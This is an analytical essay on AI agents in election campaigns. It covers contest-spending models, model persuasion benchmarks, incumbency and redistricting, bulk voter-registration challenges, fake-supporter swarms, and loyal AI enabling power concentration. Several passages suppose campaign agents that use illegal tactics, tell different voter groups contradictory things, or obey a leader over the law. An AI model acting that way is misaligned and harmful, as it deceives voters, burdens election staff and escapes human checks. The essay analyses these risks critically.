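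The power *r* measures how decisive a difference in effort is. Equal spending gives each side a 50% chance of winning, whether each spends $1,000 or $1 billion. A side that spends twice as much as its rival has a 67% chance if *r* is 1 and an 80% chance if *r* is 2.

Suppose the seat is worth $20 million to each candidate and their backers. Each side raises its spending until another dollar adds only a dollar of expected value. When both sides spend *x*, another dollar adds $20 million × *r* / 4*x*, so each side stops at $5 million × *r*.

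| *r* | Chance of winning with twice the rival's spending | Spending by each side | Expected gain for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | $2.5 million | $7.5 million |
| 1 | 67% | $5 million | $5 million |
| 2 | 80% | $10 million | $0 |

At *r* = 2, the two sides together spend as much as the seat is worth, and each still has a 50% chance of winning. AI that makes effort more decisive can therefore increase the waste without changing either side's odds.

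The calculation breaks down when *r* is above 2. At *r* = 3, it predicts that each side would spend $15 million and expect to lose $5 million, when it could spend nothing and lose nothing. But if one side spent nothing, the other could win with a few dollars, so neither can settle on a fixed amount. *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) showed that the sides then vary their spending at random, and that on average the total doesn't exceed the prize. This helps explain why players in an earlier experiment, with a prize of $8, spent much less than the formula predicted when *r* was 3. They spent $3.34 each, and the formula predicted $6. When *r* was 1, they spent $2.24 each, close to the predicted $2.

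Levitt's rule that doubling a campaign's spending gains about one percentage point of the vote gives a rough value of *r* for the invented race. If one candidate in a level race doubles their spending, they lead by 2 points and their chance of winning rises to 69%, so *r* is about 1.2. If AI doubled the number of votes that money buys, the same candidate would lead by 4 points and have an 84% chance of winning, so *r* would be about 2.4.

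Making effort cheaper has a different effect from making it more decisive. If AI halves the price of every text and phone call for both campaigns and *r* stays the same, each campaign spends as much as before but sends twice as many messages.

The formula has limits as a forecast. Real spending is often far below the value of the prize, a puzzle called the Tullock paradox in *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests* (Dickson et al., 2022). The formula also treats all campaigning as waste, although voters learn something from it. And it assumes that each side has other uses for its money, which is true of candidates and donors. But an agent ordered only to win will spend its whole budget whatever *r* is, so any restraint has to come from the people who fund it.

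Corchón points out that two evenly matched sides would both be better off if someone banned the contest, because their spending only keeps them level. Britain's spending caps work partly in this way. But when *r* is 1, a side that values the prize more than about 2.4 times as much as its rival does is better off fighting, so it has a reason to oppose a cap.

### Harms that add up

Voters and election offices suffer from both agents' actions, even when those actions have no net effect on the result. If each agent in the invented race discourages 10,000 of the other side's supporters from voting, the deficit is still 6,000 votes, but turnout falls from 300,000 to 280,000. If each campaign holds 20,000 conversations under the most persuasive conditions in Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier study, voters receive about 262,000 inaccurate claims, compared with 131,000 from one campaign alone. An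 election office swamped by one campaign's filings would have to deal with the other's too.

Economists have also studied contests in which a player can spend money on damaging the rival. Hausken (2016) cites a model by Konrad in which this option may increase total spending, and one by Chen in which more capable competitors attract more attacks. If Chen's result applies to elections, the more capable candidate would face more attacks from the other side's agent.

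Suppose both agents in an evenly matched race could use an illegal tactic that improves their candidate's margin by 1,500 votes. If only one agent uses it, that candidate's chance of winning rises to 55%. If both do, the chance returns to 50%. If we ignore the risk of exposure, each agent does better by using the tactic whatever the other does, so two goal-maximising agents both use it and neither gains. If one agent acts as a lawful manager and refuses, its rival keeps the advantage, so a candidate who orders an agent to obey the law is less likely to win unless someone stops the rival before the vote.

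### When one agent is better

The two sides' efforts also don't cancel out when one agent is better than the other. If one side's dollar does twice as much as the other's and *r* is 1, each side spends about $4.4 million to compete for a $20 million prize, and the side with the better technology wins 67% of the time. Their combined spending is less than the $10 million that two equal sides would spend in total. Unequal agents can thus waste less money than equal ones, but access to technology then has more influence on who wins the seat.

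AI models differ in how well they persuade. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report an experiment with 6,157 people in November 2025 about the minimum wage or college fees for illegal immigrants. Apart from a control group that talked to no model, each person talked to one of four models, which argued against the person's existing view. Some models were told only to persuade, and others were also told to rely on information. The table shows how many percentage points each model moved support for the policy in the direction it argued for.

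| Model | Both instructions | Plain | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The overall estimates are imprecise because results varied between issues. On the minimum wage alone, Claude's lead over Grok (16.7 points to 10.7) is too large to be explained by chance. But GPT-5 did about as well as the best combination in the table or nearly as badly as the worst, depending on which of two instructions it was given. A campaign that tests its instructions might therefore gain more than one that only buys a better model. All four models are now a year old, so the ranking may have changed.

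Suppose both campaigns in the invented race hold 20,000 text conversations. The agent has the stronger model and converts 800 people, the top estimate for texting. If the rival's model is weaker by the same proportion as Grok, it converts about 505. These offset most of the agent's conversions, leaving a net gain of 295, which closes less than a tenth of the deficit.

The gap is wider when one side has AI and the other relies on people. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments pitting AI against human persuaders, the AI persuaded 48% of the participants who had opposed the proposal at the start, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of humans.

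Two campaigns using the same model might not have equal chances, because the model might be more persuasive for one side. All four models that Chen and colleagues tested in November were more persuasive when they argued for the liberal position. Different people heard the two sides, so the cause could be the participants, the issues or the models.

So far, richer campaigns don't seem to produce much more AI content than poorer ones. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, ran detection software on websites, emails and X posts from a dataset of 12,977 American candidates between 2023 and 2025. Candidates with about $238,000 used only 4% more AI content than those with about $20,000, and Republicans used 5% more than Democrats. The largest difference was between incumbents and challengers, with incumbents using about 20% less.

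The software flagged only 7.6% of texts and 6.1% of images, so these differences are between small quantities. It also can't detect AI that chooses which voters to target or plans a budget. Of 129 candidates who reported paying for AI tools, 48% had no detectable AI content. The even spread of AI writing is therefore weak evidence of who would have the best agent.

Access could also come to depend on who is in power. In *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) noted that the Trump administration had used executive orders and federal purchasing to push AI companies away from what it called "woke" values. They also expected the Republican lead in adopting AI to widen. A company that depends on government contracts may hesitate to sell its best model to the opposition, although no such refusal is publicly known.

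### What a campaign leaves behind

After the election, the campaign still has records on voters, a list of donors, an online following and allies who expect something in return. An agent told to win the seat and keep it would treat all of these as resources for the next election.

The data is the easiest to reuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an election as a loop in which what a campaign learns from contacting voters becomes its data for the next race. In a discussion of India, it argues that efficient targeting sends campaigns back to the same seats each time and leaves half the electorate without contact. In the invented race, an agent that learned mainly about undecided renters this year would find them the cheapest to approach in two years, and might never learn much about anyone else.

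Suppose the winner no longer needs the $400,000 data project or the $300,000 persuasion experiment, and returning donors give $750,000, half of what the campaign raised from new donors the first time. This gives the winner a $1.45 million head start over a new challenger. By Levitt's rule, having that much on top of a $4 million budget adds a little under half a percentage point of the vote and raises the chance of winning an even race to about 59%. The true figure is probably lower, because voters move and donors lose interest.

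The loser also keeps a database and a donor list, and can use them in a rematch or rent them out, but only the winner gets the office. The economist David Lee compared parties that barely won a House seat between 1946 and 1998 with parties that barely lost one. A narrow win raised the party's share of the vote at the next election by about 8 percentage points, far more than the data and donors add in the example. However, the political scientist Gary Jacobson found in 2015 that the incumbency advantage had shrunk to levels last seen in the 1950s.

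Members of the House have staff who help constituents with problems such as a missing pension payment, and they can write to voters at public expense. Interest groups also prefer to support someone who already has a vote in Congress. An incumbent can reward an endorsement with a meeting or an amendment, while a defeated candidate has little to offer. An agent could keep track of thousands of such obligations. Too many promises would leave the member less free, but this would matter to the agent only if it lost votes.

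House rules bar members from using official resources for campaigning, so the campaign cannot simply take over the office's records of who asked for help. If the same agent answered constituents' letters and ran the campaign, only its instructions and the limits on its file access would keep the two jobs separate.

Media channels are harder to value. A following built over two campaigns lets the incumbent reach people without buying advertisements, but reaching people doesn't guarantee persuading them. The covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested had its users' attention for eight weeks and barely changed their opinions.

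### Winning by changing the rules

An agent told to keep winning would soon compare the cost of winning votes with the cost of changing how elections work. State legislatures draw the boundaries of most House districts. If a new map replaced 10,000 of the rival's voters with 10,000 of the candidate's own, the margin would improve by 20,000 votes, more than three times the original deficit. Converting enough voters to get the same gain would cost about $13.3 million, at $1,333 each, and the campaign would have to pay it again at the next election. The map could last ten years, though several states redrew theirs ahead of schedule in 2025.

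A member of the House doesn't draw the district map, so the agent would first need influence over state legislators. It might put money and volunteers into their races, including in places where the candidate isn't on the ballot. Human parties already do this. The Supreme Court made this strategy safer in 2019, when it ruled that federal courts can't hear complaints that a map unfairly favours a party.

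The same reasoning applies to voter registration, campaign finance and privacy law. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the people who could regulate campaign data are the ones whose campaigns hold it, and "no jurisdiction has escaped that conflict without a court".

An incumbent might also try to make public opinion hard for a successor to change. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models leaders who need majority support for a policy and can pay to shift opinion, with larger shifts costing disproportionately more. A single leader who is unsure which policy will be best next year prefers an evenly divided public, because a small shift is then enough to reverse the majority. When two opposed leaders alternate in power, each also has a reason to push opinion so far that the other would not pay to reverse it. For example, if a rival would pay to shift opinion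 by at most 10 points, a majority of just over 60% is safe.

Cheaper persuasion makes such a majority easier to build, but also easier for the rival to overturn. In the model, opinion stays where a leader puts it, whereas Acharya and colleagues estimated that campaign leads shrink by more than half each week. The model may fit slow influences such as schooling better than it fits advertising.

### Loyal AI and the concentration of power

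Some researchers worry that AI could let a small group take control of one or more countries. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, divides the danger into three parts: AI helps a few people acquire power, they use it to disempower most others, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully challenge it.

The argument starts from the fact that rulers have always needed other people's help. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay an order, ministers or generals can remove a leader, and workers, whose taxes the government needs, can strike. If loyal AI systems did enough of these people's work, a leader could manage without those who can now refuse. The AI would only have to obey the leader, as a goal-maximising campaign agent obeys its candidate, and would not need aims of its own.

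*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks such concentration among the world's most pressing problems. It describes three routes to it that could reinforce each other: seizing an institution, for example with military AI trained to obey a head of state over the law; becoming rich enough to bypass institutions; and weakening most people's ability to understand events and act together. A campaign agent already does some of the third. Elections might continue, but in a fast-changing economy they could be too infrequent to have much influence.

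A campaign shows the first step on a small scale. An agent that replaces a few dozen campaign staff also removes the people who could have resigned or told a reporter, and it won't refuse in their place unless its developer has trained it to. Governing a country without people's cooperation is much harder, because AI would also have to replace a great many officials, police officers and soldiers.

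### Courts, term limits and rival parties

A member of the House holds one of 435 votes and commands no army or police force. States run American elections through thousands of local offices, so a winner has no single system to capture. Federal judges serve for life and can overrule Congress. Rival parties have their own agents and strong reasons to expose what the winner is doing. 80,000 Hours concedes that democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship, that mature ones almost never have coups, and that there may be a long path from seizing one institution to making all the important decisions.

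Some of these barriers are weaker than they look. Presidents can't be elected more than twice, but members of Congress have no term limits. Where term limits exist, they remove the officeholder, but the party keeps its data, donors and agent for the next candidate. Courts often rule on conduct after the election it affected is over. Federalism protects the country better than it protects each state, because a party that controls a state's legislature and governorship can change many of that state's election rules.

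Hungary's election in April 2026 is recent evidence that an entrenched government can still lose. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had won two-thirds majorities in four elections from 2010 to 2022. Political Capital's *The Desire for Change Swept Away the Orbán Regime* (2026) calls the system an "informational autocracy", a government that relies heavily on controlling what people hear. It argues that the regime became trapped in its own information bubble. The Journal of Democracy describes the contest as heavily stacked in Fidesz's favour. Yet *Elections in Hungary* (Gizińska, 2026) reports that with 98.9% of votes counted, Péter Magyar's Tisza party had 53% of the vote to Fidesz's 38%.

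The electoral system, which Fidesz had redesigned in office, rewards the largest party. It gave Tisza 138 of 199 seats, enough to amend the constitution. An agent that tilts the rules towards whoever comes first therefore risks helping its rival, who may come first next time. It would do better to tilt them towards its own side's voters, as a partisan district map does.

Orbán lost only after 16 years in power, and Chatham House asks in *Hungary election* (2026) whether the system he built will survive his defeat. He still depended on officials, journalists and police officers who could see that the public had turned against the government. His defeat is good evidence that control of the media and the rules isn't enough to keep power. It can't show what would happen if a leader no longer needed those people, because no government has yet been in that position.

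## Which tactics are ordinary and which grow dangerous with AI

Orbán lost partly because he still depended on other people, as anyone who runs for the House does. A human campaign has to coordinate workers, who can refuse, resign or call a reporter. Its candidate and consultants have reputations to protect, and it needs voters' attention. An AI agent needs far fewer workers, so there is much less chance that one will object. It also weakens the fear for reputation, but voters still have only as much attention as before. AI therefore makes the most difference to tactics that used to take a lot of work and don't depend on voters listening.

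### What holds human campaigns back

The Wisconsin Working Families Party's *WFP Memo* (2025) shows how much labour ordinary outreach takes. Before the state's Supreme Court election in April 2025, the party knocked on doors and dialled phones about 220,000 times and held some 25,600 conversations. Sending 36,868 postcards about the race also meant recruiting and supplying 703 volunteers.

A year later, before the next election to the same court, the Convos chatbot texted over 1.1 million people and just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. The human effort had produced two and a half times as many conversations from a fifth as many attempts. The comparison is rough because the party counted its own conversations, and because voters may have been readier to talk in 2025, when the race was the most expensive judicial election in American history. Still, the chatbot saved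 the labour of holding conversations but did not make people more willing to have them.

Some tactics didn't require a large staff even long before AI. Tech Policy Press' *What You Need to Know About Generative AI's Emerging Role* describes two men who used robocalls to spread falsehoods to Black voters about voting by mail. A court sentenced them.

Staff can also expose a campaign's misconduct. In the 2018 absentee-ballot scheme in North Carolina's ninth district, the operative McCrae Dowless relied on local people to collect ballots. One of them, Ginger Eason, told a television reporter that Dowless had paid her $75 to $100 a week for this work. Another worker described the scheme under oath to the state elections board. The candidate's son, a federal prosecutor, later testified that he had warned his father about Dowless before the campaign hired him. The next day the board ordered a new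 election.

The New Hampshire robocall came to light in a similar way. Steve Kramer had paid Paul Carpenter, a magician, $150 to make the recording that imitated Biden's voice, and Carpenter told NBC News about the job. An agent could have made the recording itself, so there would have been no hired person to tell reporters about it. But an agent would still have needed people to collect paper ballots in North Carolina.

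When software replaces staff, the model may still refuse, and an agent's instructions and actions usually leave a written record, which can be better evidence than a worker's memory. But investigators have to know there is a record worth asking for, and they often find out from workers like Eason and Carpenter.

Suppliers can refuse too. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, told NPR that he didn't think it was ethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters. A campaign that heard this from Peerly could go to a competitor or run its own model.

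Fear for reputation is a weaker restraint when an AI agent runs the campaign, because only the candidate has a career to lose. Companies that sell AI texting told NPR that their clients don't like to disclose using it, partly because nobody knows how voters will react. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine being contacted by a campaign they disagreed with, through either a person or a chatbot. It reports penalties both for trying to persuade and for using AI. A candidate who expects to be penalized for using AI has reason to avoid it or to hide it.

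### Five questions to ask of a tactic

These limits suggest five questions:

1. Was labour the limit?
2. Does the tactic work without the voter's attention or consent?
3. Does the harm remain if the rival does the same?
4. Does it burden people outside the contest, such as election staff or donors?
5. Does its effect outlast the election?

If only the first answer is yes, AI will bring more of an ordinary tactic. The other four questions are about whether more of it would do harm. One serious harm can outweigh several small ones, so the answers don't add up to a score, and the verdicts in the table also take account of the evidence.

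| Tactic | Current practice | What limited it | What AI changes | Evidence | Yes to | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring voters to choose whom to contact | Routine | Analysts and surveys | Cheaper analysis, same need for survey answers | Moderate on choosing contacts, weak on tailored messages | 1, 2, 5 | Mostly ordinary |
| Open text conversations with an AI | Dozens of campaigns in 2026 | People to answer replies | Answers everyone at once | Strong in paid experiments, weak in real campaigns | 1 | Ordinary if honest |
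| Pre-ticked boxes and alarmist appeals | Common in 2020 | Staff to write and test them | Thousands of versions, varied by donor | Strong on refunds | 1, 2, 3, 4 | More dangerous, mainly to donors |
| Deepfakes of the rival | Prominent in 2026 | Studio costs, fear of a backlash | Cheap to make, still costly to show | Weak on votes | 1, 3, 5 | Somewhat more dangerous |
| Imitation newspapers and sources planted for chatbots | About 1,300 sites in one network by 2020 | Writers | Articles at almost no cost | Conflicting | 1, 2, 3, 5 | Dangerous where little else is published |
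| Networks of fake supporters | Small operations, few with much reach | Paid posters | Thousands of lasting personas | Weak on votes | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Potentially very dangerous |
| Faked-voice calls telling people not to vote | Rare | Fear of punishment, helpers who talk | No helper needed | None on turnout | 2, 3 | More dangerous just before the vote |
| Paying a sham candidate | Occasional | Finding someone who will run and keep quiet | Little | Moderate, from one very close race | 2, 3, 5 | Dangerous without AI |
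| Challenging voter registrations in bulk | Nearly 100,000 in Georgia in two years | The work of preparing each filing | A separate case against every voter | Strong on the burden, weak on votes | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Much more dangerous |
| Redrawing districts | Routine where one party controls a state | Control of the legislature | Little, since mapping software is already good | Strong | 2, 3, 5 | Dangerous without AI |

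Deepfakes may be less dangerous than their publicity suggests, because much of what AI advertisements do is old. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Republicans used AI to show their opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. Campaigns have long done this with edited photographs. In a survey of consultants cited by FiftyPlusOne, only 15% called generating creative content a valuable use of AI. The new harm is that voters may stop believing real recordings, and a rival's deepfakes make that worse.

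Sources planted to influence chatbots' answers reach few voters so far. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study, commissioned by a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, which estimated that people ask chatbots 650,000 questions about politics a week. Spread evenly, that is about 1,500 for each House district, across all political subjects. But voters who get a false answer about a little-known candidate may see no other information that contradicts it.

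A tactic that doesn't need voters' consent can still fail if voters notice it. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which made the interference obvious. Velez and colleagues point out that subtler interference also has to appear in what a chatbot says, so outsiders can look for it by asking the same questions repeatedly and comparing the answers. Outsiders would have to find the accounts in a network of fake supporters before they could check it that way.

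### Honest conversation with every voter

Suppose the agent talks to every voter who will reply, tells them the truth and says that it is an AI. The main obstacle to doing this before was the human work it required, but the agent never gets tired. Voters choose to take part and can stop at any time. If the rival campaign does the same, voters hear from two well-informed advocates. This looks better for democracy than many of the advertisements it might replace.

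Using AI to listen to voters could also change what candidates stand for. Shamaine Daniels, whose campaign used an early AI robocaller, says in Tech Policy Press' *Forget Deepfakes* that her platform might have been very different if she could have listened to voters this way in earlier races. A campaign with a few volunteers hears mostly from people who come to meetings. With an agent, it could also hear from a night-shift worker who texts at 4 a.m.

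Voters can't easily tell whether the agent is being honest. In the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. So an agent that started to exaggerate would lose little of its audience's trust.

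Reporters and rivals can check a television advertisement, but they can't see 20,000 private conversations unless voters share them. In *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, Bayar (2026) warns that campaign chatbots may give voters false information or make promises that the campaign doesn't endorse. For example, an agent might tell renters that the candidate's first priority is rent control and homeowners that it is cutting property tax. Each conversation would seem reasonable, but at least one group would be hearing something false.

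A campaign could deal with much of this by publishing the agent's instructions and list of facts, and by letting journalists question it while posing as different voters. It would also have to treat a reply as permission for one conversation, not for 40 more messages. Under those conditions, talking to everyone is an ordinary tactic on a much larger scale. If being faithful means maximising the chance of winning, the agent would accept these conditions only if breaking them would lose votes.

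### Lawful challenges filed by the thousand

Some challenges to voters' registrations are valid, and a citizen who notices a mistake on the roll should be able to report it. An AI that helps one person write a clear, well-founded challenge does no more than a helpful lawyer would.

The rules, however, developed when each filing took somebody's time. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) makes this point about citizens' initiatives, in which voters propose a law and collect signatures to put it on the ballot. Drafting a proposal that could survive in court used to take legal expertise, which kept the number of proposals down. Altman argues that one motivated person with an AI subscription can now do what used to take a team of lawyers. The effort of filing also limited how many registration challenges election offices had to handle.

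If it costs an agent one cent to write a challenge, 10,000 cost $100. If an official earning $30 an hour spends 15 minutes on each, the county pays $75,000. If the rival's agent then files 10,000 challenges against the other side's voters, the county's total rises to $150,000, and neither campaign may have gained an advantage. The Tullock contest includes only what the competitors spend, so it would leave out nearly all of this cost.

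Bulk challenges also burden voters. A person who has lived at the same address for 20 years may have to prove it, and may not learn of the challenge until they try to vote. This is why bulk challenges are judged more harshly than open conversation, even though both can be lawful. The voter never agreed to be part of a challenge and can't end it by ignoring it.

Election offices could use AI to sort the filings, but many aren't ready to. Bode and Groome report that Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, described a sizeable communication gap between AI companies and election officials. Even officials with access to the tools may lack the skills or time to use them well.

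A refundable deposit might restore some of the old limit. Suppose each challenge required $5, returned if it succeeded, and everyone's first ten were free. If challenges succeeded about as often as ProPublica's minimum count implies for Georgia, an agent filing 10,000 in one person's name would lose about $49,000. It could avoid the deposit by recruiting 1,000 supporters to file ten each, but any of them could refuse or tell a reporter.

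### The sceptics' case

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. They say AI misinformation can do damage only if AI produces more falsehood than reliable information, the falsehood reaches people, and it then persuades them. They consider reaching people the main bottleneck, since time and attention are finite.

Simon and Altay support this with experiments much larger than most studies of AI. In one, 1.7 million persuadable voters were each targeted with an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal effect. In another, researchers removed political ads from participants' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. Simon and Altay also argue that the people who consume most misinformation go looking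 for it. They can already find plenty online, so adding more wouldn't necessarily lead people to read more.

Simon and Altay's report came out in July 2025, before the largest experiments on conversations with AI, which showed bigger effects than advertisements usually have. But the field experiment by Velez and colleagues supports the report's main point, because its chatbot rarely had an opportunity to persuade anyone.

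They argue that trusted news sources will avoid misleading people with AI because exposure would destroy their audience's trust. This argument fits an election agent badly, because a fake supporter can disappear on election night and doesn't need to keep an audience. Their case is also about persuasion, so it hardly applies to filings that work without persuading anyone. They name voter disenfranchisement and intimidation of election officials among the threats that deserve more attention than AI-made content. AI could add to disenfranchisement through bulk challenges.

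### The case that AI changes elections in kind

In their essay, which Local News Matters republished, Fung and Lessig consider what an election would mean if machines decided it. They describe two courses open to a president who won because of Clogger. The president could carry out the party's policies, although these might have had little to do with why people voted as they did. Or the president could have no programme beyond doing whatever the machine predicted would win the next election.

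The first worry requires the agent to be very persuasive. But in the invented race, it wins by converting 3,001 of 300,000 voters, and the other 99% vote as they would have anyway, for whatever reasons they had. Fung and Lessig could answer that the converted 1% decided the race. They did, but a late advertisement or a rainstorm can also decide a close race.

A candidate could follow the agent's advice even if its messages changed nobody's mind, so the second worry doesn't depend on how persuasive the agent is. Politicians already follow polls, but they still decide how to respond to them. An agent that drafted the policy, tested it on simulated voters and scheduled the announcement would leave them much less to decide.

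Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an early version of the Science paper, that a crowd's judgment is valuable only if its members judge independently. One operator running a thousand personas can make a single opinion look like a thousand independent ones. People who realise this may retreat to private groups. The personas could also harass a journalist or candidate until that person withdrew from public life, which would affect politics without changing any voter's mind.

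They also explain why honest swarms wouldn't cancel out malicious ones. Social media often rewards outrage and fear, and honest groups can't pretend to be other people or exploit people's biases. An honest campaign's agent would therefore have fewer tactics available on a platform that favours its opponent.

Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and both sides can use this finding. A sceptic can see it as further proof that persuading people online is hard. Schroeder and colleagues see it as a sign of how much human labour limited the operation, since people post slowly and test few messages. Only evidence from actual AI swarms could settle this, and according to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), nobody has yet proven that fully autonomous ones are in wide use.

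The sceptics also worry about trust. In a later article, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that careless use of AI by governments, parties and the media could erode trust even if it hardly affects election results. If people believe politicians are using AI to meddle with elections, Simon writes, democracy may suffer whether or not the belief is true.

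### Gains for small campaigns and voters

In *Who Will Be the First American Candidate to Harness AI?*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) accept many of the dangers but also expect benefits. Their best example is Anno Takahiro, an independent who ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024. An AI avatar of Anno answered 8,600 questions on YouTube over 17 days, and Anno used hundreds of comments to revise the campaign's manifesto. Anno came fifth of 56 candidates, then founded the party Team Mirai and won a seat in the upper house in 2025. In February 2026 the party won 11 seats in the lower house.

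Team Mirai's rise shows that a new party can use AI openly and attract voters. It doesn't show that the party won its seats because of AI, since voters may have liked its policies or its novelty. But unlike an established party, a first-time independent probably wouldn't have had the staff to answer 8,600 questions without AI.

Schneier and Sanders also expect AI to help with relational organising, in which supporters ask their own friends to vote or volunteer. An assistant could draft a message to each friend that mentions things the two have talked about. They say this won't work if one person's assistant merely contacts another's, because no human notices and nobody's vote changes. The method also depends on people trusting their friends, and heavy use of AI could weaken that trust if friends begin to suspect that software wrote the messages.

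Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap persuasion could either spread influence or concentrate it. It might help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. But it might also give more influence to the companies that build the best models, even if every campaign can use them, because those companies can decide which positions their models will argue for.

### The evidence that would settle it

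Much of the disagreement arises because those who warn about AI persuasion focus on what happens once a conversation starts, while sceptics focus on how seldom one does. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for both in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, including the cost of getting the voter to engage, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

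Those prices are far too optimistic for the agent in the invented race. At those prices, it could buy its 3,001 conversions for between $144,000 and $222,000, a small part of its budget. But the experiments measured opinions on policies such as immigration and the minimum wage, which are easier to change than a vote for Congress. Chen and colleagues also found traditional persuasion much easier to scale, because few voters will talk to a campaign's chatbot. The models they tested are now old, but a better model doesn't by itself make more people reply.

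The sceptics are least sure about small races. Simon and Altay allow that AI content could have a stronger effect where little other information circulates. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* reports that researchers have suggested the same about contests below the national level. It also describes an archive of campaigns' AI material that its authors built because there was so little systematic evidence.

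One House race is too small to show whether a chatbot's texts win votes, but several campaigns could pool and publish the results of randomised tests. The texting companies have enough customers to run such a trial, though a disappointing result would cost them business.
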